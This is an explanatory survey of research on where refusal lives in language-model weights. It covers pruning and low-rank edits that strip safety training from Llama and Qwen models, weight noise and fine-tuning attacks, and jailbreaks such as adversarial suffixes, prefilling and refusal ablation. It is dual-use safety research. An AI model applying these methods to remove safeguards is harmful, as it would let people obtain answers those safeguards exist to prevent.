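# Sparse safety-critical weights and safety basins in language models

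## What it means for safety training to be fragile in a model's weights

Safety-critical weights are the numbers inside a language model whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, while it keeps most of its other abilities. A safety basin is the region around a model's current weights within which random changes leave its refusals intact. Both terms come from research that studies safety training by altering the model instead of users' requests. The worry behind this work is that safety training may be easy to undo. A broader question is whether it gets easier or harder to undo as models grow.

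### Weights, layers and training

A language model is a neural network that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn text into a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters. Once training stops, the weights determine how the model behaves. A model with seven or eight billion weights is small by present standards.

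The weights are stored in matrices, or rectangular tables, which are grouped into layers that process the text one after another. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer has two parts. Self-attention carries information between positions in the text, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, write a weight in either part as W_ij, the entry in row i and column j of its matrix. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the chat versions of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. They found that in the MLP matrices, the weights important for safety overlap less with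 those important for general ability than they do in the attention matrices.

In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and slightly adjusts every weight so that the words that actually follow become more probable. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage as the source of a model's broad knowledge and notes that it leaves the model without guardrails. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and reinforcement learning (RL) uses rewards. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims at the behavior the developers intend, which in these studies mostly means refusing harmful requests. All the stages adjust the same weights, and developers do not normally set aside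 a block of the network for safety, so only experiments can show whether refusal is concentrated in a small part of the network or spread through all of it.

Researchers test whether a model still refuses by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests. The share it answers is the attack success rate (ASR). A harm judge classifies each response as an answer or a refusal. The judge can be another model or a crude search for stock refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used the phrase search. General ability, or utility, is measured by accuracy on ordinary benchmarks such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions.

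### The loss landscape

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model gives the desired text a high probability. If a model had only two weights, its loss could be drawn as a landscape, with one weight running east and west, the other running north and south, and the height of the ground at each point showing the loss for those two values. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle in a hollow. If the hollow has a wide, flat floor, the weights can change considerably before the loss rises, but if it is narrow, even a slight change raises it sharply.

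The shape of the landscape also depends on which quantity is plotted on the vertical axis. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted failure on benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, and found flat basins with steep walls. When they plotted likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth. One possible explanation is that a model can lose confidence in an answer before it gives a different one. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, since inside a basin the model's sentences often change while its final answer stays correct.

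Nobody can draw the terrain for seven billion weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) puts the limit at a two-dimensional surface. The usual way round this is to cut a slice, a method that Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, refined. Start from the trained weights θ, pick two directions δ and η (each a list of changes, one for every weight), and plot

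f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη)

as α and β vary. The result looks just like the two-weight picture, which makes it easy to over-read.

In billions of dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost exactly perpendicular. Peng and colleagues give the cosine of the angle between them as √(2/(πn)) for n weights, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random slice is therefore also nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including the path that training took. Li and colleagues, working with image classifiers, found that 40 to 90% of the variation in training paths lay in only two dimensions, and that random slices captured almost none of it. They also showed that the curvature visible in a random slice is a weighted average of the curvatures of the whole surface, so one steep direction among billions of gentle ones barely affects it.

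In an idealized case, refusal collapses as soon as the weights move one unit along one particular direction, and no other movement matters. A random step of length r advances only about r/√n along that direction, where n is the number of weights. To make refusal collapse, a random step therefore has to be about 1.4 units long in a model with two weights and about 84,000 units long in a model with seven billion. Someone who can find the direction still needs to move the weights only one unit.

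A change of fixed size can affect some layers more than others. Li and colleagues point out that in some networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten, divide those of the next by ten, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing. The same change may then wreck the layer with small weights but have no effect on the layer with large ones. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale each random direction, layer by layer, to match the size of the weights. Chen and colleagues instead add noise of the same typical size to every weight. The widths in the two papers are therefore in different units, and a comparison between two models can mislead if their weights differ in scale.

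### Three meanings of "fragile"

People who call safety training fragile sometimes mean that few weights carry it. Researchers test this by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights whose removal ends refusal but preserves utility, and arrived at about 3% of the weights. In a model with seven billion weights, that is still 210 million. The search has to preserve utility because a model also stops refusing if it loses the ability to write sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity could serve as a "model-intrinsic metric" of brittleness. It measures a property of the model itself, so it complements attempts to break the model with clever prompts.

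Or they may mean that refusal fails under a small random disturbance. Here the quantity of interest is the width of the safety basin, which Peng and colleagues found around all four of the open chat models they examined. Chen and colleagues give a definition that works for any ability. Let S(θ) be the model's score on some benchmark, between 0 and 1, and let ε be noise that adds to each weight an independent random number of typical size σ. The model has a σ-basin on that benchmark if

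S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ,

where E is the average over the noise and τ is a small tolerance. The largest σ that passes is a measure of width.

In the remaining sense, safety training is fragile if even one short change to the weights can badly damage it. To measure this, one fixes the length of the change and looks for the direction that raises the failure rate most. Trying every direction is impossible, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the direction step by step to raise the failure rate, rescaling the change to the fixed length each time. Such a search can show that a damaging change of a given length exists, but it can't rule out a shorter one. In every model they tried, they found directions in which performance dropped abruptly, for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as much as for safety. A short worst-case distance therefore doesn't by itself show that safety is more fragile than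 the model's other abilities.

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Llama-2-7B-chat keeps refusing harmful requests when its weights are changed randomly within a wide neighborhood. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because earlier fine-tuning results had suggested that small changes to the weights would undo its safety training. Yet when they fine-tuned the same model on ten harmful examples, its ASR on 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. The training data determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, so that direction is far from random, though it need not be the worst one.

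The number of safety-critical weights is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning will do, because a model can lose most of its refusal behavior even when those weights are held fixed. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless instructions, with and without freezing the 67% of weights that scored highest for safety. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the attack success rate was 85% with those weights frozen and 91% with nothing frozen. Freezing helped more when there were only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, in which case keeping the safety-critical weights unchanged would not be enough to preserve refusal.

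Random tolerance and worst-case distance are mathematically linked, but only weakly. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem to a model's average score when noise of size σ is added to its weights. If that average is p, then after any further change of length d, in any direction, the average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wider basin therefore gives a better guarantee even against deliberate damage. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they establish an average safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. Noise of that size, spread over some seven billion weights, has a total length of about 250. But under the same formula, a directed change of length about 0.004 is enough to lower the guaranteed average to one half. A basin that looks wide in a plot can therefore provide almost no guarantee against a deliberately chosen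 change, though the true breaking point may be well beyond 0.004, since the theorem gives only a lower bound.

### Why researchers measure it

Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can alter them, and some companies that keep their weights private let customers fine-tune the model through a paid service. A safety test of the released model does not cover these altered versions, and nobody can test them all in advance. Peng and colleagues wanted a score that would estimate the risk before any fine-tuning, without assumptions about the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues hoped to explain why cheap fine-tuning undoes safety training so well, and to encourage training methods that make safety harder to isolate from the rest of the network.

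Such measurements might also bear on an older theoretical dispute. In June 2022, Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that "capabilities generalize better than alignment", meaning that they keep working better in situations far from those of training. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which some AI system masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled feats, and "in the same stroke" its alignment proves shallow. He reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, so almost any training pulls a system toward general competence, while nothing of similar strength pulls its goals toward the ones its developers intended. Earlier that month, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that training corrects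 false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that fits the test cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Both writers support their arguments with the example of human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

Others reject the argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Steven Byrnes's review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* covers several replies, including Beren Millidge's claim that the reverse is likely true. Quintin Pope disputes the analogy with evolution. He argues that humans pulled away from other animals because they could pass on ideas much faster, and that language models already take in human ideas at such a rate, so there is no reason to expect a second jump of that kind. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and human supervision each side assumes.

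One could infer from Soares's post, which makes no prediction about weights, that if alignment is shallow in his sense, it might also be shallow in the network, a thin layer of late adjustments on top of growing abilities. The inference is loose because generalization concerns how a model with fixed weights handles new situations, whereas pruning and noise change the weights and keep the requests the same. Soares expects systems to improve on alignment measures before the sharp left turn, and he would not count a model's skill at answering moral questions as much evidence either way. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without the turn. Measurements in weight space can test whether alignment is a thin layer in the network much more directly than they can test his forecast.

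That reading would be more plausible if safety became more fragile relative to other abilities as models grew, given the same alignment training. For example, the share of weights that carries refusal might shrink with size, or refusal might break under noise that leaves mathematics and general knowledge intact, with the gap in tolerance widening as models grow. Testing this requires models of several sizes, and measurements of the basin's width for other abilities as well as for safety. The results would bear more strongly on Soares's own claim if the models with the most fragile refusals in weight space also failed most often on unfamiliar kinds of request.

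This reading would be weaker if refusal became as hard to remove as arithmetic in larger models. It would also be weaker if harmless habits from post-training, such as a preferred answer format, were as easy to remove as refusal is now, because the thinness would then be a property of late training in general and have little to do with alignment. Evidence that alignment training reorganizes the underlying abilities, instead of only controlling access to them, would also count against it. Orgad and colleagues report evidence on both sides of this last point. They describe refusal as a gate that safety training builds without changing the abilities behind it. But they also found that alignment training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a smaller and more separable set of weights, and that the separation grows stronger in larger models.

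## Pruning and low-rank experiments that remove refusal

The figure of about 3% of weights comes from an experiment by Wei and colleagues at Princeton University, which several later groups have repeated or adapted. The hard part was finding weights that serve only safety, because much of refusing a request relies on ordinary language ability. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, they point out, a model has to interpret the request for a list of steps, identify fraud as illegal and harmful, and compose a refusal. They therefore scored every weight separately on refusals and on harmless tasks, and removed those that mattered for refusals but little for harmless tasks.

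Their paper calls individual weights "neurons", so its "3% of neurons" means 3% of weights. Elsewhere in the field, a neuron usually means a unit that combines many inputs and has thousands of weights.

### Scoring weights and directions

Wei and colleagues took two attribution scores from research on compressing networks, where engineers want to delete the weights that matter least. SNIP multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss:

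I(W_ij) = average over examples of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

The gradient ∂L/∂W_ij measures how fast the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by its own magnitude, so the product of the weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01. When the examples are harmful requests paired with refusals, deleting a high-scoring weight should noticeably change the probability of refusing.

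That estimate is a linear approximation for one weight at a time, whereas the experiments delete millions together. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it. Researchers can therefore use the score only to pick candidate weights, and must delete them and test the model to see whether refusal depends on them.

Wanda needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that the weight acts on:

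I(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here X_j is the vector of values that input j takes over all the examples, and ‖X_j‖ is its Euclidean length. A large weight contributes almost nothing to the layer's output if its input stays near zero. Wanda estimates how much removing a weight changes that output, while SNIP estimates the change in the model's final loss.

The third method, ActSVD, works with directions instead of single weights. Each matrix in Llama-2-7B-chat has rank 4,096, which means that its outputs can vary along 4,096 independent directions. Wei and colleagues ran refusals through the model, collected a matrix's outputs WX, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that orders directions by how much of the output lies along them. If the columns of U are the top r directions, then

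Ŵ = UUᵀW

is the matrix of rank r or less that best reproduces the original outputs. Wei and colleagues call each one-directional piece of the matrix a "rank". Removing a single rank can change every weight in the matrix slightly, so a percentage of ranks is not comparable with a percentage of weights.

### Why the utility weights have to come out first

Suppose that one row of a matrix has six weights, with these made-up scores:

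| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 7 |
| F | 1 | 2 |

If the scores add up, deleting the two weights with the highest safety scores, A and B, would remove 17 of the 30 points of safety but also 19 of the 30 points of utility. Another method starts with the top four weights for safety (A, B, C and D) and excludes any that are also among the top three for utility (A, B and E), which leaves C and D. Deleting those two would remove 11 points of safety and only 2 of utility.

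This is the set difference. If S^s(q) is the top q% of weights for safety and S^u(p) the top p% for utility, Wei and colleagues remove

S(p, q) = S^s(q) − S^u(p).

They make the selection separately in every row of every matrix, and they tried many values of p and q.

Orthogonal projection does the same job for directions. Imagine that refusals push a matrix's output northeast and ordinary answers push it east. Removing the whole northeast component would take away some of the eastward movement that ordinary answers need, so Wei and colleagues remove only its northward part. In symbols, Π^s keeps the part of an output that lies along the top safety directions, Π^u does the same for utility, and I leaves the output unchanged. The piece to remove is

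ΔW = (I − Π^u) Π^s W,

and the edited matrix is W − ΔW.

### The results on Llama 2

The experiments used the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. For the safety scores, Wei and colleagues collected the 7B model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list of such requests. For the utility scores, they used harmless instructions and answers. They kept another 100 AdvBench prompts for testing. They measured utility as average accuracy on six multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks of reading, science and common sense, and the unmodified 7B model scored 0.58.

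The experiments measured attack success rate (ASR) in three settings. In ordinary use, the model answered each request once, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). In the suffix setting, each request ended in a string of characters that an algorithm had optimized in advance to defeat refusal. In the sampling setting, the model produced five random answers, and the attack counted as a success if at least one was harmful.

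Removing 2.41% of the 7B model's weights by set difference brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.92 in ordinary use, 0.97 with suffixes and 0.95 with repeated sampling. Accuracy fell to 0.51. Guessing on these six benchmarks would score about 0.375, so the edited model lost roughly a third of its margin over guessing. This loss is one of several reasons for caution about the 3% figure. The low-rank edit preserved accuracy better, at 0.58, with ASRs of 0.71, 0.97 and 0.91 in the same three settings. Wei and colleagues describe this edit as affecting fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, but their main example removes at most six ranks from each matrix.

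Deleting the top safety weights directly, without the isolation step, removed the 7B model's safety completely and lowered its accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the top safety rank from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. A judge that searches for refusal phrases will count incoherent text as a successful attack, so a high attack success rate (ASR) for a model in that state is weak evidence about its safety.

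In the adversarial settings, removing far fewer weights was enough to break refusal. After losing 0.86% of its weights, the 7B model still refused 94% of harmful requests in ordinary use and kept its accuracy of 0.58, but adversarial suffixes succeeded 97% of the time and repeated sampling 89%. Pruning doesn't account for all of the suffix successes, because the suffixes already worked on some prompts against the unmodified 7B model. The 13B model is the better test because none of the suffixes worked on it before pruning. Removing less than 1% of its weights raised the suffix ASR from zero to between 0.82 and 0.92. The low-rank edits separated safety from utility less well at 13B. Of the five best edits that Wei and colleagues list, four left ordinary ASR between 0.30 and 0.41, and the one that reached 0.91 reduced accuracy to 0.52.

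In a check on the scores, deleting the weights that ranked lowest for safety made the 7B model slightly harder to attack and left its accuracy above 0.5. Deleting 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened refusal. The scores therefore help identify which weights refusal depends on.

### Whole neurons instead of single weights

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, removed larger pieces of the model, namely whole neurons and channels. They reason that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with some stock refusals. They argue that such a simple choice should depend on few units.

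Li and Kim score each unit by multiplying how much its activity varies across a set of examples by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They compute the score once for safety (I_S) and once for utility (I_U), then sort the units into four types. Safety-critical units have a high I_S relative to I_U, and utility-critical units have the reverse. Redundant units score low on both. The rest are complex units, which serve both purposes. Subtracting one score from the other serves the same purpose as the set difference. Li and Kim adjusted the size of each group by removing units and checking which ability declined.

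| Units removed | Share of units | ASR with system prompt | ASR without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat: none | – | 3% | 18% | 58.3% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 19% | 84% | 56.9% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 23% | 48% | 42.7% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 6% | 19% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: none | – | 2% | 29% | 61.2% |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 80% | 93% | 57.6% |
| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 16% | 24% | 44.4% |
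| Redundant | 6.6% | 1% | 24% | 60.8% |

The rows for utility-critical and redundant units serve as controls. In Llama 3, removing the safety-critical units, 1.4% of the total, ends refusal, while removing nearly five times as many units of either other type has much less effect or almost none. In Llama 2 without a system prompt, removing the safety-critical units also reduces refusal clearly more than removing the other types. With a system prompt, the model still refuses about four in five requests after losing them, and removing the utility-critical units reduces refusal slightly more. A system prompt of a few sentences can apparently offset much of the effect of pruning.

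### Eight models, dense and sparse

The Llama models in these experiments are dense, which means they use every weight to process every word. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights per word. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026, Findings of the ACL) compares the two designs.

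Their attribution score, Expected Safety Impact, is

ESI(θ_i) = |σ(θ_i) · ∂S/∂θ_i|.

S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's own responses to harmful requests are safe. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, SNIP instead uses the likelihood of a fixed refusal text. The factor σ(θ_i) is a standard deviation that estimates how much the weight is likely to vary. SNIP uses the weight's size in place of this factor.

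To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights instead of setting them to zero. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise on the top 1% of weights by this score raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise on the top 1% by SNIP score raised it to 37.6%, and noise on a random 1% left it almost unchanged at 15.6%. Noise on the weights ranked highest by the first score also raised ASR from 3.2% to 24.2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 9.1% to 33.1% in Qwen3-235B-A22B, two mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, and from 20.1% to 66.8% in Mixtral.

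The random control rules out noise alone as the cause. But Qi and colleagues measured only ASR in this test, and they didn't first remove utility weights from the selection, either for their own score or for SNIP. They therefore compared their score with a plain SNIP ranking, and Wei and colleagues had already found that deleting the top weights in that ranking severely damaged general ability. There is some indirect evidence that the noisy models could still function. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance with the request, counted as a success, so gibberish should not have passed.

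Adding noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights also raised the ASR of Qwen2.5-14B's base version, which had no safety training, from 55.1% to 78.5%. Any contribution these weights make to refusal therefore did not come from explicit alignment training.

### A repeat aimed at memory faults

In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-chat again, concerned that accidental or deliberate memory faults could change some of the weights of a model stored on a phone. If refusal depends on a small region of weights, that region might need special protection. They chose weights to delete using the Wanda score with set difference, then limited the deletions to one kind of matrix at a time.

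When Karamat and Chamon removed 2.95% of the weights, selected across all matrices, the attack success rate (ASR) was 91%, close to the original result, and accuracy on a compact set of benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 47.1%. Deleting only the selected weights in the down-projection matrices, which return each MLP's output to the rest of the network, removed 0.19% of the model's weights and gave an ASR of 53% and an accuracy of 51.6%. These deletions were about 6% of the full selection but produced more than half of its ASR. Still, 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights, and they caution that they simulated the changes in software and did not show that a hardware attack could make them.

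An ASR of 53% from 0.19% of the weights is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' 6% from 0.86%. The choice of score and matrix may explain part of the gap, and the system prompt may explain some of it too. Wei and colleagues included the system prompt in their tests of ordinary use, and in Li and Kim's tests on the same model, leaving it out raised ASR after pruning from 19% to 84%. Karamat and Chamon also left comparisons with random deletion to future work, which matters most for their smallest edits. Deleting 0.04% of the weights, all in the attention output matrix, gave an ASR of 20%, but without a random control it is unclear how much of that comes from the choice of weights.

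### Where the safety-critical weights lie

The four studies agree that a small share of the network has a large effect on refusal. They agree less about its location.

| Study | Models | What changed | Where safety appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B | Single weights; output directions | Throughout the network, more separable from utility in MLPs |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Whole neurons and channels | 1.3–1.4% of units |
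| Qi and colleagues | Eight models, 8B to 235B | Noise on single weights | Dense: value matrices and MLPs in middle layers. MoE: experts in late layers |
| Karamat and Chamon | Llama-2-7B-chat | Single weights; output directions | MLP down-projection, then attention output matrix |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row, so every row supplies the same share of top safety weights. Their selection therefore could not be concentrated in a few layers, even if safety were. Qi and colleagues add up the scores of all the weights in a layer, which favors parts with many weights. Most of the weights in an MoE model are in the experts, so the experts could have the highest total just because they contain more weights. That would not explain why the late layers score higher than the early ones, which have just as many weights.

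Other groups' results differ too. According to Li and Kim's survey of related work, Yiran Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced safety to fewer than 1% of neurons, mainly in early attention layers, while Shen Li and colleagues (2024) traced it to a run of consecutive layers that holds about 28% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights. The matrices that stand out in the two 2026 studies all shape what a layer passes on. An attention layer's value matrix determines what content it moves between positions, and its output matrix and the MLP's down-projection write results back for later layers to read. The query and key matrices instead determine which positions that content comes from. A matrix's role may therefore be a better clue to its importance for safety than its depth in the network, on which the studies conflict.

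Li and Kim also examined safety training across layers, without removing anything. They fine-tuned pairs of models, one with safety training and one without, and compared the internal state produced by a harmful request with the states produced when a refusal or a compliant opening followed it. In the safety-trained models, the state for the request alone was closer to the state with the refusal, and in Llama 3.1 this pattern was strong from the earliest layers onward. A safety-trained network can therefore differ at every depth from one without safety training, even if only a few units are critical to removing refusal.

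### Needed, but not the whole mechanism

If deleting a set of weights stops a model from refusing but leaves it able to answer ordinary questions, that set was necessary for refusal as that model performed it, though each weight in the set may not have been. More than one set can have this effect. In Llama-2-7B-chat, under some conditions, most refusals end after deleting weights chosen with SNIP or Wanda, deleting whole neurons, or editing six directions per matrix.

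These experiments don't show that the deleted weights are the whole safety mechanism. The set difference excludes any weight that serves both safety and utility, like A and B in the example, however much refusal relies on it. In Li and Kim's sorting of Llama-2-7B-chat, such complex units make up about 71% of the total. They write that safety is "relying on (not constructed by)" the safety-critical units. They also argue that the smallest set whose removal breaks refusal is often too small to provide it, just as removing a fuse turns off a lamp that needs many other parts to work. Accordingly, freezing the critical weights during later training gives only limited protection.

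To test whether a few weights are enough for refusal, researchers would have to build refusal into a model instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues came close to this when they trained only the top 1% of weights in the base version of Llama-3-8B on examples of refusal. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41% to below 10%, nearly as far as when they trained every weight, while training a random 1% left it above 30%. A well-chosen 1% can therefore be enough to add refusal, provided the other 99% already supply the understanding of language that refusal requires.

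That understanding seems to be widely available in the network. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. Yet deleting the heads that best made the distinction raised ASR less than removing the weights chosen by set difference, for the same loss of general ability. Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it may therefore depend on different parts of the model, with recognition spread more widely than refusal.

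## Experiments that remove the ability to produce harmful answers

A model that has stopped refusing still has to write the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that produce harmful answers and deleted them. Wei and colleagues had done the opposite, deleting the weights responsible for refusal. If harmful answers draw on the whole network, as ordinary writing seems to, no small deletion should stop them without also damaging other abilities.

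### A score with a sign

The method uses the SNIP score but keeps the plus or minus sign that Wei and colleagues discarded:

I(W_ij) = average over examples of W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

The examples here are harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so a low loss means the model is likely to give the harmful answer. Each weight's score is W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij, and setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about the negative of that score. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −0.5 scores −0.01, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +0.5, the score would be +0.01, and deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. A search that used the unsigned score would delete both kinds of weight, and their effects would partly cancel. Orgad and colleagues delete only weights with negative scores.

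The researchers needed harmful answers to compute the scores, but safety-trained models rarely give them. They therefore disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to AdvBench requests. To identify the weights that ordinary tasks need, they used examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, after filtering out anything related to safety. They dropped the sign of the scores for this second set because they wanted to protect every weight to which ordinary answers are sensitive, in either direction. They then removed the protected weights from the list of candidates, using the same set difference as in the refusal experiments.

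The main tests covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The deletions removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

### Testing with refusal out of the way

An intact model refuses most harmful requests, so refusals alone can't show whether it could have written the answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the models with jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past refusal. In prefilling, the tester supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues. In refusal ablation, the tester uses Wei and colleagues' method to delete the weights behind refusal. The harshest test combined the two. Most of the requests came from HEx-PHI, a list separate from AdvBench, and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations.

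The harm judge was StrongREJECT, which scores each response from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful content. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that earlier automatic judges overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters. One reason is that jailbreaks that defeat safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Some pruned models responded with only a repeated letter, which a search for refusal phrases would have counted as compliance.

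On AdvBench requests with prefilling, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in the 14B Qwen. The cost in general ability was small. Both models lost four percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions and four or five on a set of six reasoning and reading benchmarks. Other attacks gave these scores before and after pruning:

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
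|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests plus a known jailbreak instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The reductions are large in most cases, but not all. With 16 invented examples in the prompt instead of 256, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, no better than the unpruned model's 0.218.

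Pruning removed much less of the harmful ability when the combined attack used HEx-PHI requests. The pruned Llama scored 0.35, about half of the unpruned model's 0.67. The pruned 14B Qwen scored 0.13, but the 32B model still scored 0.46, compared with 0.66 when only refusal was removed, without prefilling. On AdvBench requests, pruning reduced scores under the same attack by 82 to 95%, using the best setting for each model that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five points. Pruning these weights therefore worked better on the kind of request used to select them than on harmful requests in general.

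### Many kinds of harm, overlapping weights

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms depend on the same weights by selecting weights using one category of harmful request, deleting them, and testing the model on another category. They used a judge model and then a manual check to exclude examples that belonged to both categories, such as malware that steals personal data. Deleting weights selected using only malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the other pairings gave similar results.

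The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped. Orgad and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. Overlap was consistently higher between two kinds of harm than between any kind of harm and trivia questions, where it was close to zero. Trivia is a weak comparison, though, because harmful answers in these datasets tend to be long and compliant, often with numbered steps, whereas a trivia answer is a few words. Some of the shared weights could therefore affect the form of the answers more than their harmfulness. Orgad and colleagues protected weights important for Alpaca instructions, many of which also call for long answers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

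Two controls test whether the choice of weights matters. In the first, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matching the original deletion in the number taken from each part of the network and in the sizes of the weights. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the same number from just below them. This reduced harmful answers by less than the original deletion did, and the difference was largest under the combined attack and in the two Qwen models. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also impaired instruction following more. The ranking evidently helps identify the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, but there is no sharp boundary below which weights stop contributing. Deleting 0.0005% of the weights is enough to reduce harmful answers substantially, but the mechanism that produces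 those answers probably involves more weights than that.

### Recognizing and explaining harm

A pruned model could fail to write malware because pruning removed its information about what malware is. Orgad and colleagues tested this possibility by asking models whether requests were harmful and why. Many pruned models refused to answer even these questions, so every row of the table except the last comes from tests with a prefilled opening.

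| Measure | Llama 8B, before | After | Qwen 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain, without prefilling | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

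The pruned models keep much of their ability to recognize and explain harm. Orgad and colleagues understate the losses in detection and explanation by calling them minimal. The pruned Llama misclassified about a third of harmless requests as harmful, and the scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a quarter of the scale. But these losses are much smaller than the loss of harmful answers, which is evidence that producing harmful text and reasoning about it rely on partly different weights.

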